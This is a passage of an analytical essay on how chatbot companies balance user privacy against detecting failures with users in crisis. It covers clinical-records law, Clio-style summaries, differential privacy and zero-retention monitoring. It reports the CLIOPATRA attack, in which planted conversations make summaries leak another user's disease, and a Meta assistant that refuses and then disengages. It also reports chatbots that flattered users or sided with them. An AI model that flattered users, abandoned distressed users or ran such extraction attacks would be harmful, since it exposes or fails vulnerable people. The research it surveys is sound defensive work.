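Critics of police welfare checks, in which officers visit someone to see whether they are safe, warn that these visits can end in force or in a hospital stay against the person's will. With chatbots, mistaken visits are a greater danger because so many flags are wrong. If police acted on flags alone, most of their visits could easily be to people who had shown no real sign of danger. Christakis cites an armed police call-out in Strasbourg to show what is at stake when companies decide which chats to refer, and adds that their criteria and error rates are almost entirely hidden from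 the public. OpenAI says it does not refer self-harm cases to the police, which avoids this problem for as long as the practice lasts.

A hotline's rules are evidence of what the people who run it believe about callers, but not of how many callers share the fear or would have accepted help they did not ask for. Under the New York policy, a caller in immediate danger who refuses help may die.

### Chatbots whose operators cannot read the logs

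Proton's chatbot, Lumo, keeps no readable history on the company's servers. Proton's *Lumo security model* explains that the user's device encrypts each message with a temporary key, then encrypts that key so that only the server running the language model can unlock it. Proton's other systems pass the message along without being able to read it. The model's server decrypts the message, generates a reply, encrypts the reply and keeps neither, so the device has to resend the whole conversation with every new message.

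Users with an account can still keep their old chats. Proton stores these encrypted, and only the user's password unlocks them. Someone like Rottenberg could therefore leave a transcript that the company cannot read but her family could, if they got into the account.

The text is readable on the model's server while the server processes it, so users have to trust Proton not to log it. Homomorphic encryption, which allows computing on data while it stays encrypted, would keep the text unreadable there, but Proton reports that in experiments a reply took more than a day.

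Meta tries to use hardware to keep conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, private. In May 2026 it launched Incognito Chat on WhatsApp and in the assistant's own app. Meta promises in *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (2026) that it cannot see inside the secure environment that processes the messages, and that it does not save the conversations. Closing the app or locking the phone ends the session, according to TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026). Christakis considers it the first mass-market case of confidentiality that depends on a system's design instead of a company's promise.

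Outsiders need a way to check the design, and Meta points to public logs, hosted by the internet company Cloudflare, that should let them do so. TechRepublic reports that the security firm Secorizon examined 40 sections of these logs in May and found that 30 had never moved past their starting state and 10 had not started. This casts doubt on whether outsiders could verify the system at that time, but it is not evidence that Meta could read anyone's chats.

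Neither company says much about how it handles users in crisis. Proton's descriptions of Lumo's privacy and security do not mention such users, so any help would have to come from the model's reply. In *Meta launches WhatsApp 'incognito' mode to address privacy concerns for AI chats* (Chan, 2026), Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, says that on harmful topics the assistant will steer the user towards helpful information if it can, then refuse to answer, and eventually stop interacting. This may be sensible when someone keeps asking for instructions, but it could be the wrong response to someone who has told nobody else about their distress, and Meta would have no transcript from which to find out.

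Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) announced that the company would notify supervising parents when a teenager's ordinary chats suggest that the teenager may be at risk, in addition to showing the teenager helplines. Unlike a helpline link, which can appear without any message leaving the conversation, an alert requires a system that analyses the chat and tells someone else about it.

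### How to fix failures nobody sees

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, believes that what people ask an AI should remain private. But in a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline, he warned of a lack of accountability for the assistant's answers in Meta's Incognito Chat. If a chat contributed to a death, neither the family nor Meta could retrieve it. The most serious objection to keeping no logs is that a company loses its easiest way to discover that its safeguards are failing.

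One reply is that developers can look for failures before users encounter them. The Jed Foundation's *When AI Hurts the Youth It Claims to Help* describes how the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ChatGPT in 2025 with 1,200 prompts and got harmful content more than half the time. The models have changed since then, but this kind of testing doesn't require users' private chats. Companies whose services keep no logs can invite more of it. Proton, for example, runs Lumo on openly available models, so outsiders can try scripted crises on models similar to the system its users talk to.

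Testing a chatbot with single prompts misses faults that develop over weeks, but simulated users can help find them. A company can have one model play a person whose condition worsens over hundreds of messages, then examine how its chatbot responds. The simulation still has to be based on real conversations, but a small number of donated or already public ones may be enough.

Safeguards can also act during the conversation without keeping a record. A classifier can score a message in memory, trigger a helpline link and discard the score. The referral can be discreet too. ThroughLine's *Privacy Policy* describes a crisis-resource finder that anonymises visitors' technical data before storing it and does not track individuals.

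Such safeguards do not always work. Common Sense Media's *Meta AI* reports that the assistant's crisis resources sometimes failed to appear even when teenagers explicitly described self-harm. Testing found this fault, which supports the first reply and weakens the third, but testing could not show how many real teenagers had received no helpline number.

Users could report some of the remaining failures themselves. Proton's *Lumo privacy* makes one exception to its no-logs rule, for feedback that users choose to send about its models. The same feature could let them submit a crisis conversation that went badly. It would work best for people who recognise a bad answer. Allan Brooks, for example, would have had no reason to use it while he still believed what ChatGPT told him.

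## The case for handling the records as clinical records

If a user can't tell that a conversation is going wrong, someone else has to notice. In health care, other people routinely look at what patients have said in confidence. For example, a supervisor reviews a trainee's session, or a hospital committee works out why a patient got the wrong drug. The patient's words can stay private because rules limit who reads the records and for what purpose, with penalties for anyone who leaks them.

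A company that handled distress disclosures as clinical records would keep them for a stated purpose and let only a few trained people read them. Those readers would owe the user a duty of confidence, and they could study mistakes without fear that their analysis would be disclosed in a lawsuit. US law already provides for each of these, but in separate schemes that Congress and regulators wrote for clinics and hospitals.

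### Psychotherapy notes

HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, generally doesn't cover consumer chatbots. It treats most health information alike but makes an exception for psychotherapy notes. The US health department, HHS, defines these as notes that a mental health professional writes to document or analyse a counselling conversation and keeps separate from the rest of the patient's record. The definition excludes prescriptions, session times, test results and summaries of symptoms or progress.

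With few exceptions, a clinic needs the patient's specific authorisation before disclosing the notes to anyone, even another clinician treating the same patient. The exceptions include abuse reports that other laws require and warnings about serious and imminent threats. A clinic can also use the notes to train students under supervision, or to defend itself if the patient sues.

If OpenAI followed this model, it would split Dana's records in two. The ordinary file would hold account details, chat times and the fact that ChatGPT had shown a helpline number. What Dana wrote, and a reviewer's thoughts about it, would go in a separate store that the product and marketing teams could not open without Dana's specific permission.

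A safety summary looks a lot like a summary of symptoms, and a classifier score like a test result, so both would go in the less protected file even though either could reveal that Dana is suicidal. HHS's reason for the special protection also fits poorly, because HHS describes the notes as a therapist's personal record, which other people typically don't need. A company keeps a safety log so that other people can learn from it. Separate storage is a good way to keep distress disclosures out of advertising, but the rule, taken strictly, would also keep the safety team from seeing them.

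### Addiction treatment records

The federal regulations in 42 CFR Part 2 protect the records of people who seek treatment for drug or alcohol problems in federally supported programmes. In its fact sheet on the rules, HHS explains that discrimination and the fear of prosecution can deter people from entering treatment. Privacy groups predict a similar deterrent effect for chatbots.

Part 2 protects the fact that someone is a patient as well as the details of their treatment. CoE-PHI's *Criminal Court Orders Authorizing Disclosure of SUD Treatment Record* explains that police who want to use the records against a patient need a special court order, and that a subpoena, a warrant or a general court order is not enough. To grant the special order, the judge must find that the alleged crime is extremely serious, that other ways of getting the information would not work, and that the public interest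 outweighs the harm to the patient and to the treatment service.

Statements that patients make to staff in confidence get further protection. According to the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, the grounds for releasing them include an existing threat to life or of serious injury, and the investigation of an extremely serious crime.

Programmes had until February 2026 to comply with a revised version of Part 2. A patient can now give a single consent for all future treatment, payment and health care operations. Consent to use the records in legal proceedings has to be separate, and so does consent to release a counsellor's separately kept session notes. Programmes can give de-identified records to public health authorities without consent.

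Under a similar rule for chatbots, the flag on Dana's account would be as confidential as the message. A prosecutor who wanted a list of every user with a high self-harm score would have to meet the stricter test. The exception for threats to life would still be a problem, because it is not limited to threats against other people. Its plain wording could cover what Dana wrote, though someone would have to convince a judge that releasing the message was necessary to protect Dana.

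Part 2 also covers investigations of the programme itself. Under the eCFR provisions, a court can release records if other sources would be ineffective or incomplete and the public interest outweighs the harm to patients. HHS adds that investigators who obtain records by auditing a programme can't use them to prosecute its patients without consent or a qualifying court order. A similar rule would let a state attorney general examine how a company treated suicidal users, with much less risk to those users, and would meet much of the demand for accountability.

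### Reports of medical errors

When a hospital investigates its own mistake, its report may become the best evidence against it. Congress addressed this problem in the *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005*. *An Uncertain Privilege Is No Privilege At All* (Faben, Melamed and Stoltzfus Nankerville, 2024) describes the Act's purpose as letting health care providers assess their work honestly without fear that patients' lawyers would use the assessment.

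Suppose a nurse gives a patient the wrong dose. The hospital reports the error to a patient safety organization, a body that HHS has listed for this work. The organization analyses the report, perhaps alongside similar ones from other hospitals, and sends back advice. The report and the analysis are "patient safety work product". With narrow exceptions, courts can't admit them as evidence or order the hospital to produce them. One exception is for criminal cases, but only after a judge has examined the material privately and found that it contains evidence of a crime, matters to the case and isn't reasonably available elsewhere.

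The hospital may not punish an employee who reports an error in good faith. Someone who knowingly or recklessly discloses identifiable work product faces a fine, which the 2005 Act set at up to $10,000 per violation.

The protection doesn't cover the patient's medical record or any other original record, and the hospital can't hide a document by sending a copy to the safety organization. The patient's lawyer can still find out what dose the nurse gave, but usually can't get the hospital's analysis of why the nurse gave it.

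Under a shield like this, Adam Raine's parents could still obtain his chats and any scores OpenAI's systems recorded at the time. OpenAI would send an outside safety organization any later analysis of why the safeguards failed. If Anthropic and Meta reported there too, the organization might notice that the same fault affected all three companies.

The shield might also make companies more willing to look for failures, although nobody has shown that fear of lawsuits made OpenAI slow to search chats for signs of distress. But grieving families would lose access to some of a company's most candid documents. The shield probably would not cover the April 2025 warning that a ChatGPT update flattered users too much, since staff wrote it as part of an ordinary decision about a release. However, the company would have a strong incentive to send the next such warning through the protected system.

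Even hospitals can't be sure how far the protection goes. Faben and colleagues, Pennsylvania lawyers, argue that courts and litigants have misunderstood it. The protection also has deliberate gaps. HHS says a company can't use it to shield information that the company must report to the Food and Drug Administration, so regulators could still require reports of serious harm.

A chatbot company does not normally qualify, because the Act covers providers with a licence or other state authorisation to deliver health care. However, Congress let the health secretary add other kinds of organisation by regulation, so an administration could apparently try to include chatbot companies without a new law.

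### A chatbot that clinicians oversee

Grow Therapy, a US company that connects patients with more than 25,000 licensed clinicians, already runs a chatbot in a roughly clinical way. Clients use this AI coach between therapy sessions. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) covers 352,649 conversations over about ten months.

Clinicians do not read every conversation. Scult and colleagues argue that having them do so could make the service less safe, because even highly motivated people struggle to watch for rare events for more than half an hour. They describe three layers of oversight that use clinicians' time more selectively.

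The first is design and testing. Psychologists wrote the coach's instructions, which allow it to help clients reflect and practise skills but not to diagnose, recommend medication or handle a crisis. Simulated clients then test it. One asks for help with anxiety and only gradually reveals that they are taking more than the prescribed dose of a medicine. Psychologists based the tests on patterns in real conversations, so even this work depends partly on records.

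In the second layer, a separate language model checks each message for signs of suicidal thoughts, self-harm, psychosis, partner violence or a medical emergency. If the concern is mild, the coach asks how the client is and suggests sources of help. If it is serious, the system pauses the conversation, shows the 988 crisis line and notifies the client's therapist, who decides whether to restore access. Therapists can read their own clients' coaching conversations and switch the coach off. Apart from the client's therapist, only designated quality-assurance staff may read individual conversations.

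The third layer checks the whole service for faults. Another model scores every conversation, and licensed psychologists and social workers read a subset. They prioritize safety events and read more of the low-scoring and unusually long conversations. They also read a random sample of unflagged conversations to look for problems the software missed.

This review led to two fixes. Reviewers found that the system was sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis resources unnecessarily, so the company adjusted its thresholds. Reviewers also noticed that the coach tended to take the client's side in personal conflicts, increasingly so as a conversation went on. The company reduced how much of the earlier conversation the coach was given, and its scores for avoiding flattery improved. OpenAI, by contrast, uses earlier chats to recognise danger. Both approaches may be right if the model that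 checks for danger needs a long history and the model that replies does better with a short one.

Reviewers confirmed problems about four times as often in conversations that the software had rated as low quality as in the rest. The software also classified 61.9% of conversations as ending with the client using more positive or hopeful language, and 64.9% as ending with the client more motivated or more ready to act.

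These numbers are less informative than they look. The paper doesn't give the underlying rates, so a fourfold difference could mean 80% against 20% or 4% against 1%. It also doesn't report how many conversations the system paused, how many the clinicians read, how quickly therapists responded to alerts or how long the company keeps transcripts. A language model judged the changes in mood and motivation, and there was no comparison group.

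Three of the five authors work at Grow Therapy, one advises it and one is collaborating with it on research. The two repairs are still good examples of what clinicians can find by reading conversations. Judging whether the whole system prevents harm would require independent data on what happened to the clients.

### Crisis Text Line and Loris

The clinical model restricts access to a few trained people and also limits what the records can be used for. Crisis Text Line did not keep to the second limit. danah boyd's *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* (2022) is an unusually detailed account of how that happened, written by a founding board member who voted for the decision.

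The service had to store texts so that one volunteer counsellor could take over from another. It then found more uses for them, all with some connection to helping people in crisis. Supervisors read conversations to give feedback, the organisation used them to improve its training, and software trained on them put the most urgent texters first. Outside researchers got access to de-identified conversations under contract.

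The next use was commercial. In 2016 Crisis Text Line's website promised never to share the data for commercial use: "Never ever ever." Reierson (2024), a former volunteer, found in *Commentary on “Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships”* that this promise had disappeared by late July 2017. Using public records, Reierson also found that Loris.ai, a for-profit company with the same chief executive as Crisis Text Line, was formed that November and in January 2018 received a licence to use de-identified transcripts.

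boyd had hoped that Loris would teach more people to handle difficult conversations, and some board members hoped that Crisis Text Line's stake in the company would help pay for the crisis service. Loris went on to sell software for customer service agents. BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship* quotes its boast that its AI drew on "nearly 200 million messages".

Politico reported on the arrangement on January 28, 2022. Three days later, in *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service* (2022), Crisis Text Line announced that it had stopped sharing data and had asked Loris to delete what it held. It said Loris had not accessed any data since the beginning of 2020. Crisis Text Line's chief executive, Trujillo, adds in *Response From Crisis Text Line* (2025) that the organisation made no financial gain from the relationship.

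None of these accounts reports that anyone re-identified a texter. boyd knew it was possible, and the contracts with researchers prohibited it. The main complaint was that people had written to a crisis line for help and a company had used their words to build a commercial product. Perfect de-identification would not have answered that complaint. Texters received a link to the terms of service before each conversation, but boyd had always assumed that nobody would read them, and writes that "A ToS is not consent". Reierson points out that some texters were children, and the transcripts also contained the volunteers' words.

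Eysenbach (2025), in *Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai Controversy Highlights the Complexity of Informed Consent*, suggests that the main mistake was to rule out commercial sharing and then assume that people who accepted research would also accept business use. boyd, who voted for the deal between Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai, would not do so again.

Crisis Text Line has since put a short plain-language summary at the top of its terms. Since 2023, an institutional review board, a committee that checks the ethics of research on people, has overseen its in-house research. Crisis Text Line has narrowed its secondary use of conversations but still uses de-identified ones for research.

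### A user without a clinician

The obvious weakness of the clinical comparison is that Dana is not anyone's patient. A therapist who betrays a confidence risks serious professional and legal consequences. *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* (2026), an editorial in a forensic psychiatry journal, argues that AI companies do not observe the same standard. It cites reports that chatbots from Character.AI and Meta told users their chats were confidential, although the companies' policies allowed them to use the chats for training and marketing. The editorial calls for stricter enforcement of existing laws. That could stop false promises of confidentiality, but it wouldn't by itself create a duty to keep a user's secrets.

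The lack of a clinician is also a practical problem. Grow Therapy can alert a therapist who already knows the client, but OpenAI usually has no such person to contact. Some users do have a therapist, as Sophie Rottenberg did, but they might tell a chatbot much less if it reported to that therapist.

Scale makes the problem worse. Grow averages about 8,000 conversations a week on all subjects, far fewer than the distress disclosures ChatGPT receives. Clients can also switch to a general-purpose chatbot when Grow pauses their conversation. Scult and colleagues acknowledge this, though they believe clients see the benefits of a supervised service.

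Many users would not want to be patients. Someone who opens a chatbot late at night may be trying to avoid a health record. A company might also need to learn more about anonymous users before it could treat them as patients. Clinical confidentiality also has exceptions for emergencies. boyd supports Crisis Text Line's practice of contacting emergency services without consent when a texter's life is in imminent danger. If chatbot companies adopted that practice as part of the clinical model, they could cause more of the unwanted visits from emergency services that some people in crisis fear.

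Legislators could attach the duty to the record instead of to a relationship between patient and clinician. They could forbid any company that holds a distress disclosure from using it for advertising or unrelated products, whether or not the company knows the user's name. Users would not have to become patients or receive a diagnosis. Companies could also employ licensed clinicians as reviewers, who would risk their own professional standing if they misused the records. These measures would settle who may read the records and why, but not how long to keep them. None of the three US schemes sets a deadline for deleting a chat, so a company would still need to apply data minimisation.

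Someone would also have to judge proposals for secondary use. Eysenbach notes that many companies have no institutional review board, and recommends independent ethics boards of academics with no stake in the business. Even where review boards exist, they may not consider chat logs. Pisani, Gallo and colleagues (2025) explain in *Authors' Reply* that review boards often treat studies of de-identified data as outside the federal definition of human subjects research.

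Crisis Text Line had a data ethics committee of outside experts that vetted researchers' requests, though its independence can be disputed. A *Correction* (2024) in the journal that published the committee's work lists ties between the authors and Crisis Text Line that they had not explicitly declared. Pisani and colleagues maintain that unpaid advisory work is not a conflict of interest, but the journal's editors disagree.

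Pisani and colleagues report a more basic problem, which was that nobody on the committee knew about Loris. It could scrutinise academics who wanted to study the transcripts, but had no say when the organisation licensed them to a company. A board for chatbot logs would need the right to see every proposed secondary use, including the company's own commercial plans, and the power to refuse it.

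## The case for learning from conversations that no one reads

An ethics board can limit who reads the transcripts, but somebody still reads them. Some engineers want software to read them instead and give people only a summary, a count or a warning. Tetali leads a team at OpenAI that builds private infrastructure. In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali argues that safety doesn't require broad access to users' data, that privacy doesn't require giving up safeguards, and that encryption and special hardware can improve both. If that is right, a company could discover that its chatbot was failing suicidal users without a stranger opening Dana's chat. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges.

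### Summaries of groups

Anthropic built the best-documented system of this kind. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a tool that uses language models to process a large sample of Claude conversations and show what people use the chatbot for. Anthropic now calls the tool Anthropic Insights, though most researchers still call it Clio.

Suppose Dana had written to Claude. Clio first has a model answer a set question about the chat, such as what the user wants, without including anything private. For Dana the answer might be "support with suicidal thoughts the user has told nobody about". Clio turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups the answers whose numbers are close together. It discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts. A model writes a title and a short description for each remaining group, also without private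 details, and another model removes any description that still contains them. An analyst would see how many people had sought help with hidden suicidal thoughts, but not what Dana wrote.

Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations with Clio costs about $49. A person who spent five minutes on each would need more than 8,000 hours. In a test on almost 20,000 synthetic chats, Clio sorted 94% into the right broad category.

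The method can also find faults in safety systems. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared the ratings with how often Anthropic's classifiers flagged each group of conversations. The classifiers wrongly flagged people who wanted help with job applications and players discussing the combat strength of creatures in Dungeons & Dragons. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text. A company could make the same comparison for distress and learn, for example, that its classifier misses people who write about suicide in a particular slang.

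For safety work, however, Anthropic uses a version of Clio with weaker privacy protections. It keeps small groups, skips the final check, and lets a few authorised staff trace the results back to individual accounts. When a group looked suspicious, some of those staff also read flagged conversations. Anthropic tells users about this version at the end of a help page, *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* A project on crisis conversations could use either version, depending on whether Anthropic treated it as research or safety work.

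Feelings are harder to classify than topics. In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies, and one, at the University of Oxford, examined how people feel while using Claude. In its early results, from about 250,000 conversations, users tended to be more positive when Claude was warmer, and to push back more when Claude refused or disagreed. The researchers can't tell from these results which caused which.

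They also can't be sure that Claude judged the feelings correctly. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the published accuracy figures come from questions about topics and that the original tests did not cover judgements of a user's emotional state. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that poor wording had made them misleading.

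If researchers ask Claude to name the fault in every conversation and don't let it answer "none", it will name one even when there isn't one. Descriptions of a group of chats also tend to emphasise the most worrying ones, so Anthropic advises against using these descriptions to measure how common a harm is.

Mixed conversations are another difficulty, because Clio puts each chat in a single group and Anthropic estimates that about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics. Sophie Rottenberg's log contained recipes and cover letters as well as a suicide plan, and a system that gave it one label could easily have filed it under writing help.

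### What the summaries leak

Summaries of conversations can identify the people in them. Mehta (2026), in *CanaryBench*, planted invented email addresses, phone numbers and unusual phrases in 3,000 synthetic conversations and checked whether they appeared in summaries of groups of those conversations. When the summaries quoted examples from the chats, planted text appeared in the summaries of 50 of the 52 groups whose conversations contained any. Mehta then published only groups of at least 25 conversations and blanked out anything that looked like an identifier. This stopped the leaks but removed 22 of the 54 groups.

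The result overstates how well the filter works, because Mehta had given it patterns that matched the planted text. A real filter would not have those patterns and could miss a phrase like "the only midwife in town". Clio doesn't deliberately quote users, which avoids the most obvious leaks. For sensitive subjects, Mehta suggests that companies consider publishing only statistics.

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a more determined attacker, who plants conversations designed to make Clio reveal another user's secret. They built their own copy of Clio and ran it on 1,000 public chats, plus one from an invented patient. The attacker knew the patient's age, sex and one symptom, and wanted to learn the disease. When the copy ran on Claude models, the attacker named the right disease for 39% of patients, compared with 22% for an educated guess without Clio's output.

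A more cautious attacker guessed only when a summary gave the answer away. It guessed for 17% of patients and was right about all of them. The copy leaked much more information when it ran on Qwen models. The attacker then guessed for 65% of patients and was almost always right.

Larger samples offered some protection. Among 100,000 chats, the attack on the Claude version exposed only 2% of patients, even though the attacker now knew five symptoms. But Clio's final check flagged none of the 163 summaries from which the attacker had confidently extracted a disease, and gave more than half of them the top mark for privacy.

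In a different test for its 2026 studies, Anthropic gave researchers at Imperial College London the summaries, two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify a user. They could not, though they linked one group to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per group.

Anthropic also considered attackers who plant conversations, but judged this too difficult to be a serious risk. It publishes the dates of a sample only after the study, so an outsider would not know when to plant the chats or what the researchers were studying. The planted chats would also have to be selected at random from a very large volume of traffic. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance.

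Both results can be right, because the Imperial team examined summaries that, as far as anyone knows, nobody had tampered with. An abusive former partner might know Dana's age, sex and symptoms, but would still have to get dozens of chats into a sample taken on unknown dates. The risk looks small for most people, though a celebrity whose medical history is worth money has more reason to worry.

Anthropic acknowledges a simpler weakness in rules that withhold small groups. If a company publishes that 70 of 100 conversations showed low frustration and 29 medium, but withholds the "high" category because it is too small, anyone can work out that the remaining conversation showed high frustration.

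### Adding noise

The random noise in differential privacy prevents this kind of subtraction. Imagine two datasets that are identical except that only one includes Dana's conversation. A method is differentially private if every result it might publish is almost equally likely with either dataset. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the standard definition:

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

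Here x and x′ are the two datasets, M is the method, and E is any set of possible results. The privacy parameter, ε (epsilon), sets how far the probabilities may differ, so a smaller value gives stronger protection. The last term, δ (delta), is a small allowance for cases where that limit fails, and it can be zero for a simple count.

When the parameter ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so including Dana's conversation can make any result at most 10.5% more likely. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that Dana was in the data could be at most 52.5% sure after seeing the published figure.

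Suppose OpenAI wants to publish how many suicidal users did not get a helpline number because of a software fault. Adding or removing one person changes that count by at most one. The company adds a random number from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls away equally on both sides. The noise's standard deviation is √2 divided by the parameter, or about 14 when the parameter is 0.1. The table shows the range in which the published figure would fall about 95% of the time.

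| People affected | Parameter of 1 | Parameter of 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,500 | 1,497 to 1,503 | 1,470 to 1,530 |
| 50 | 47 to 53 | 20 to 80 |
| 4 | 1 to 7 | −26 to 34 |

A fault that affected 1,500 people is obvious with either parameter. With a parameter of 0.1, a fault that affected four people is invisible, because a week with no cases would produce a figure of four or more about a third of the time. The New York Times investigation found nearly 50 crises, three of which ended in death. A count with this much noise would probably reveal the crises, but could not show whether anyone had died.

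A parameter of 1 would make the four cases visible, but it could also raise a 50% suspicion about Dana to 73%. The company has to choose between protecting each person more strongly and detecting rarer failures.

Repeated publication weakens the protection because the parameters add up. For someone who appears in 52 weekly counts, each with a parameter of 0.1, the total for the year is 5.2. In the worst case, a 50% suspicion could then grow to more than 99%. People in a long crisis appear in the most counts, so they would get the weakest protection unless the company set a limit for the whole year.

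Text is harder to protect than a count. Urania, which Liu and colleagues developed at Google, adds noise when it groups conversations and when it measures the size of each group. A model then chooses up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation, and Urania adds noise to the keyword counts. Another model writes the summary from the most common keywords alone, so it cannot repeat Dana's sentence.

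Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified Clio. With no noise, Urania captured about 91% of the topics that the simplified Clio found. It captured 72% with the weakest privacy setting they tried and only 8% with the strongest. Even the strongest setting gave fairly weak protection, since the parameters for its main steps add up to 4, which in the worst case could raise a 50% suspicion to 98%. Urania also protects one conversation at a time, so someone who has written about suicide in 30 chats gets less protection than someone who has done so once.

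Larger samples make stricter settings more practical, because the noise in a count stays the same size while the count grows. In November 2026, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues reported in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* that they had used Urania on 2.1 million conversations with Gemini, Google's chatbot. With a total parameter of at most 0.04, they still got roughly 800 groups. But they studied image generation and editing, where many people follow the same trends, and they left out groups of fewer than 50 conversations. An unusual and dangerous exchange about suicide may have no similar conversations to be grouped with.

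*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for which analysts write their questions in advance. The system sorts real conversations into categories that suit the questions, then releases a table of artificial records with similar overall patterns. A safety team could use such a table to check whether ChatGPT omits the helpline more often late in a long conversation. On a public collection of chats, the system's accuracy on factual questions averaged 12.7 percentage points higher than the best earlier method's.

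Rare categories can still be too small to pass the privacy threshold. Chen and colleagues partly make up for this by having a model suggest missing categories from its general knowledge. Their system also performs poorly on questions about long sequences in which the topic keeps changing, which seriously limits its use for studying a three-week crisis like Allan Brooks's.

Noise makes attacks less reliable. Annamalai and colleagues tried their attack on a version of Urania with a privacy parameter of 25, far looser than companies typically use. The attacker's confident guesses were right only 15% to 51% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 100% for Clio in the same test. With a parameter of 50, the attacker again got the right answer every time with at least one model.

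Differential privacy protects only what the company publishes. A thief who broke into the company's servers could still copy the original chats. To protect against theft as well, a company has to delete the chats after calculating the figures.

### Removing identifying details

Sometimes a company wants to keep the text itself in de-identified form, usually for training or later research. HIPAA accepts two ways of de-identifying data, which are useful yardsticks for chatbots too. Under the safe harbor standard, an organisation removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers, exact dates and most places smaller than a state. It must also have no actual knowledge that what is left could identify someone. Under the expert determination standard, a qualified person determines that the risk of identification is very small and documents the analysis.

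The safe harbor list suits a medical form better than a conversation. The attacker in the CLIOPATRA tests began with a patient's age, sex and one symptom, all of which an organisation could normally leave in the data unless the patient was 90 or older. Dana might also write, "I'm the pharmacist here, and everyone knows about my brother's trial." Software that searches for names and numbers would find nothing to remove, but Dana's neighbours would know who had written it.

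OpenAI has released a model called Privacy Filter that labels each word in a text as safe or as one of eight kinds of private information. Other software can then blank out or replace the private words. According to Annamalai and colleagues, OpenAI runs an internal tool of the same name on chats before its models sort them into fixed categories for research, and publishes only results that cover at least 100 users. They argue that an unusual combination of categories could still identify one person, but they haven't tried to attack the system.

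They did measure how much identifying information a model leaves in after being told to remove it. In their copy of Clio, a small Claude model summarised each of the invented medical chats. Its summaries still revealed the patient's sex in 53% of cases, the disease in 49% and the age in 22%. Part of the problem may be the instructions, which gave names, places and contact details as examples but did not mention ages or diseases. A company could write better instructions, but would have to think of every detail that might matter.

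Anthropic used a better test for the 2026 studies, which was whether someone could identify the person. Under its three criteria, taken from draft European guidelines, nobody should be able to isolate one person's record, link it to information held elsewhere, or use it to infer something specific about an individual. Anthropic also imagines what British regulators call a motivated intruder, a competent person determined to identify someone using any public source, and assumes the intruder also has the most capable AI models. Such a model might need only minutes to search local news for a pharmacist whose brother was on trial.

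However, Anthropic applies this test only to the summaries it shares with researchers, not to the de-identified chats it may keep for up to five years to train its models. Full conversations contain many more clues to a person's identity than summaries do. The same concern applies to the 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations at issue in the copyright litigation.

### Monitoring chats that the company cannot open

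AI companies have also begun to offer business customers safety monitoring for chats that the companies' own staff cannot read. Anthropic adopted this approach after customers objected to a stricter policy. In June 2026 it began requiring businesses with zero data retention to accept 30 days of storage if they wanted its most capable models. It did so because some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as when a hacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden question in the hope that one will work.

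Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, employees can't read the stored chats by default. If software flags a chat, one of a small set of approved reviewers may open it. The system records every access in a log that reviewers can't change or suppress. It deletes the chats after 30 days unless software has flagged them or the law requires Anthropic to keep them.

A log like this would be valuable for consumer chats too. A reviewer who opened Dana's chat out of curiosity could not hide having done so, although someone independent would have to check the log to notice. Anthropic offers eligible organisations their own record of who has had access. In the same document, it does not offer this to individual users and says that the new rules leave consumer plans unchanged.

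Many businesses, especially in regulated industries, found even 30 days of storage difficult to accept. In September 2026 Anthropic announced an alternative in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Customers can keep the chats in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software analyses recent traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as cyberattacks, work on biological weapons and stolen passwords. It sends any flags to the customer, and no one at Anthropic has to read the chats. Anthropic planned to make the system broadly available by the end of autumn. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that customers must now find staff to handle the alerts.

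OpenAI had announced a similar system, Private Safety Processing, a month earlier in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). OpenAI's existing checks for zero-retention customers examine each exchange separately. The new system looks for patterns across related exchanges. The text stays on the customer's servers or in OpenAI's storage, encrypted with keys only the customer holds. OpenAI learns the category and severity of an alert but doesn't see the text, even when the system flags it. A customer who thinks a flag is wrong can choose to share the relevant chats.

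OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September 2026. In its August announcement, the company didn't explain how software can analyse the encrypted chats without letting the people who run it read them, and outsiders can't judge the design without knowing this.

Some information still reaches the AI companies under zero data retention. OpenAI receives its alerts, and Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers. A category and a severity reveal little about anyone's private life when they describe a cyberattack, but "Self-harm, high" beside an account name would reveal a great deal. The law may limit what a company can do with such an inference.

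### What Dana would need

Private Safety Processing does not cover consumer ChatGPT accounts, as The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes. A policy change alone would not extend it to someone like Dana, because the system relies on customers who have servers and security staff, and Dana has only a phone.

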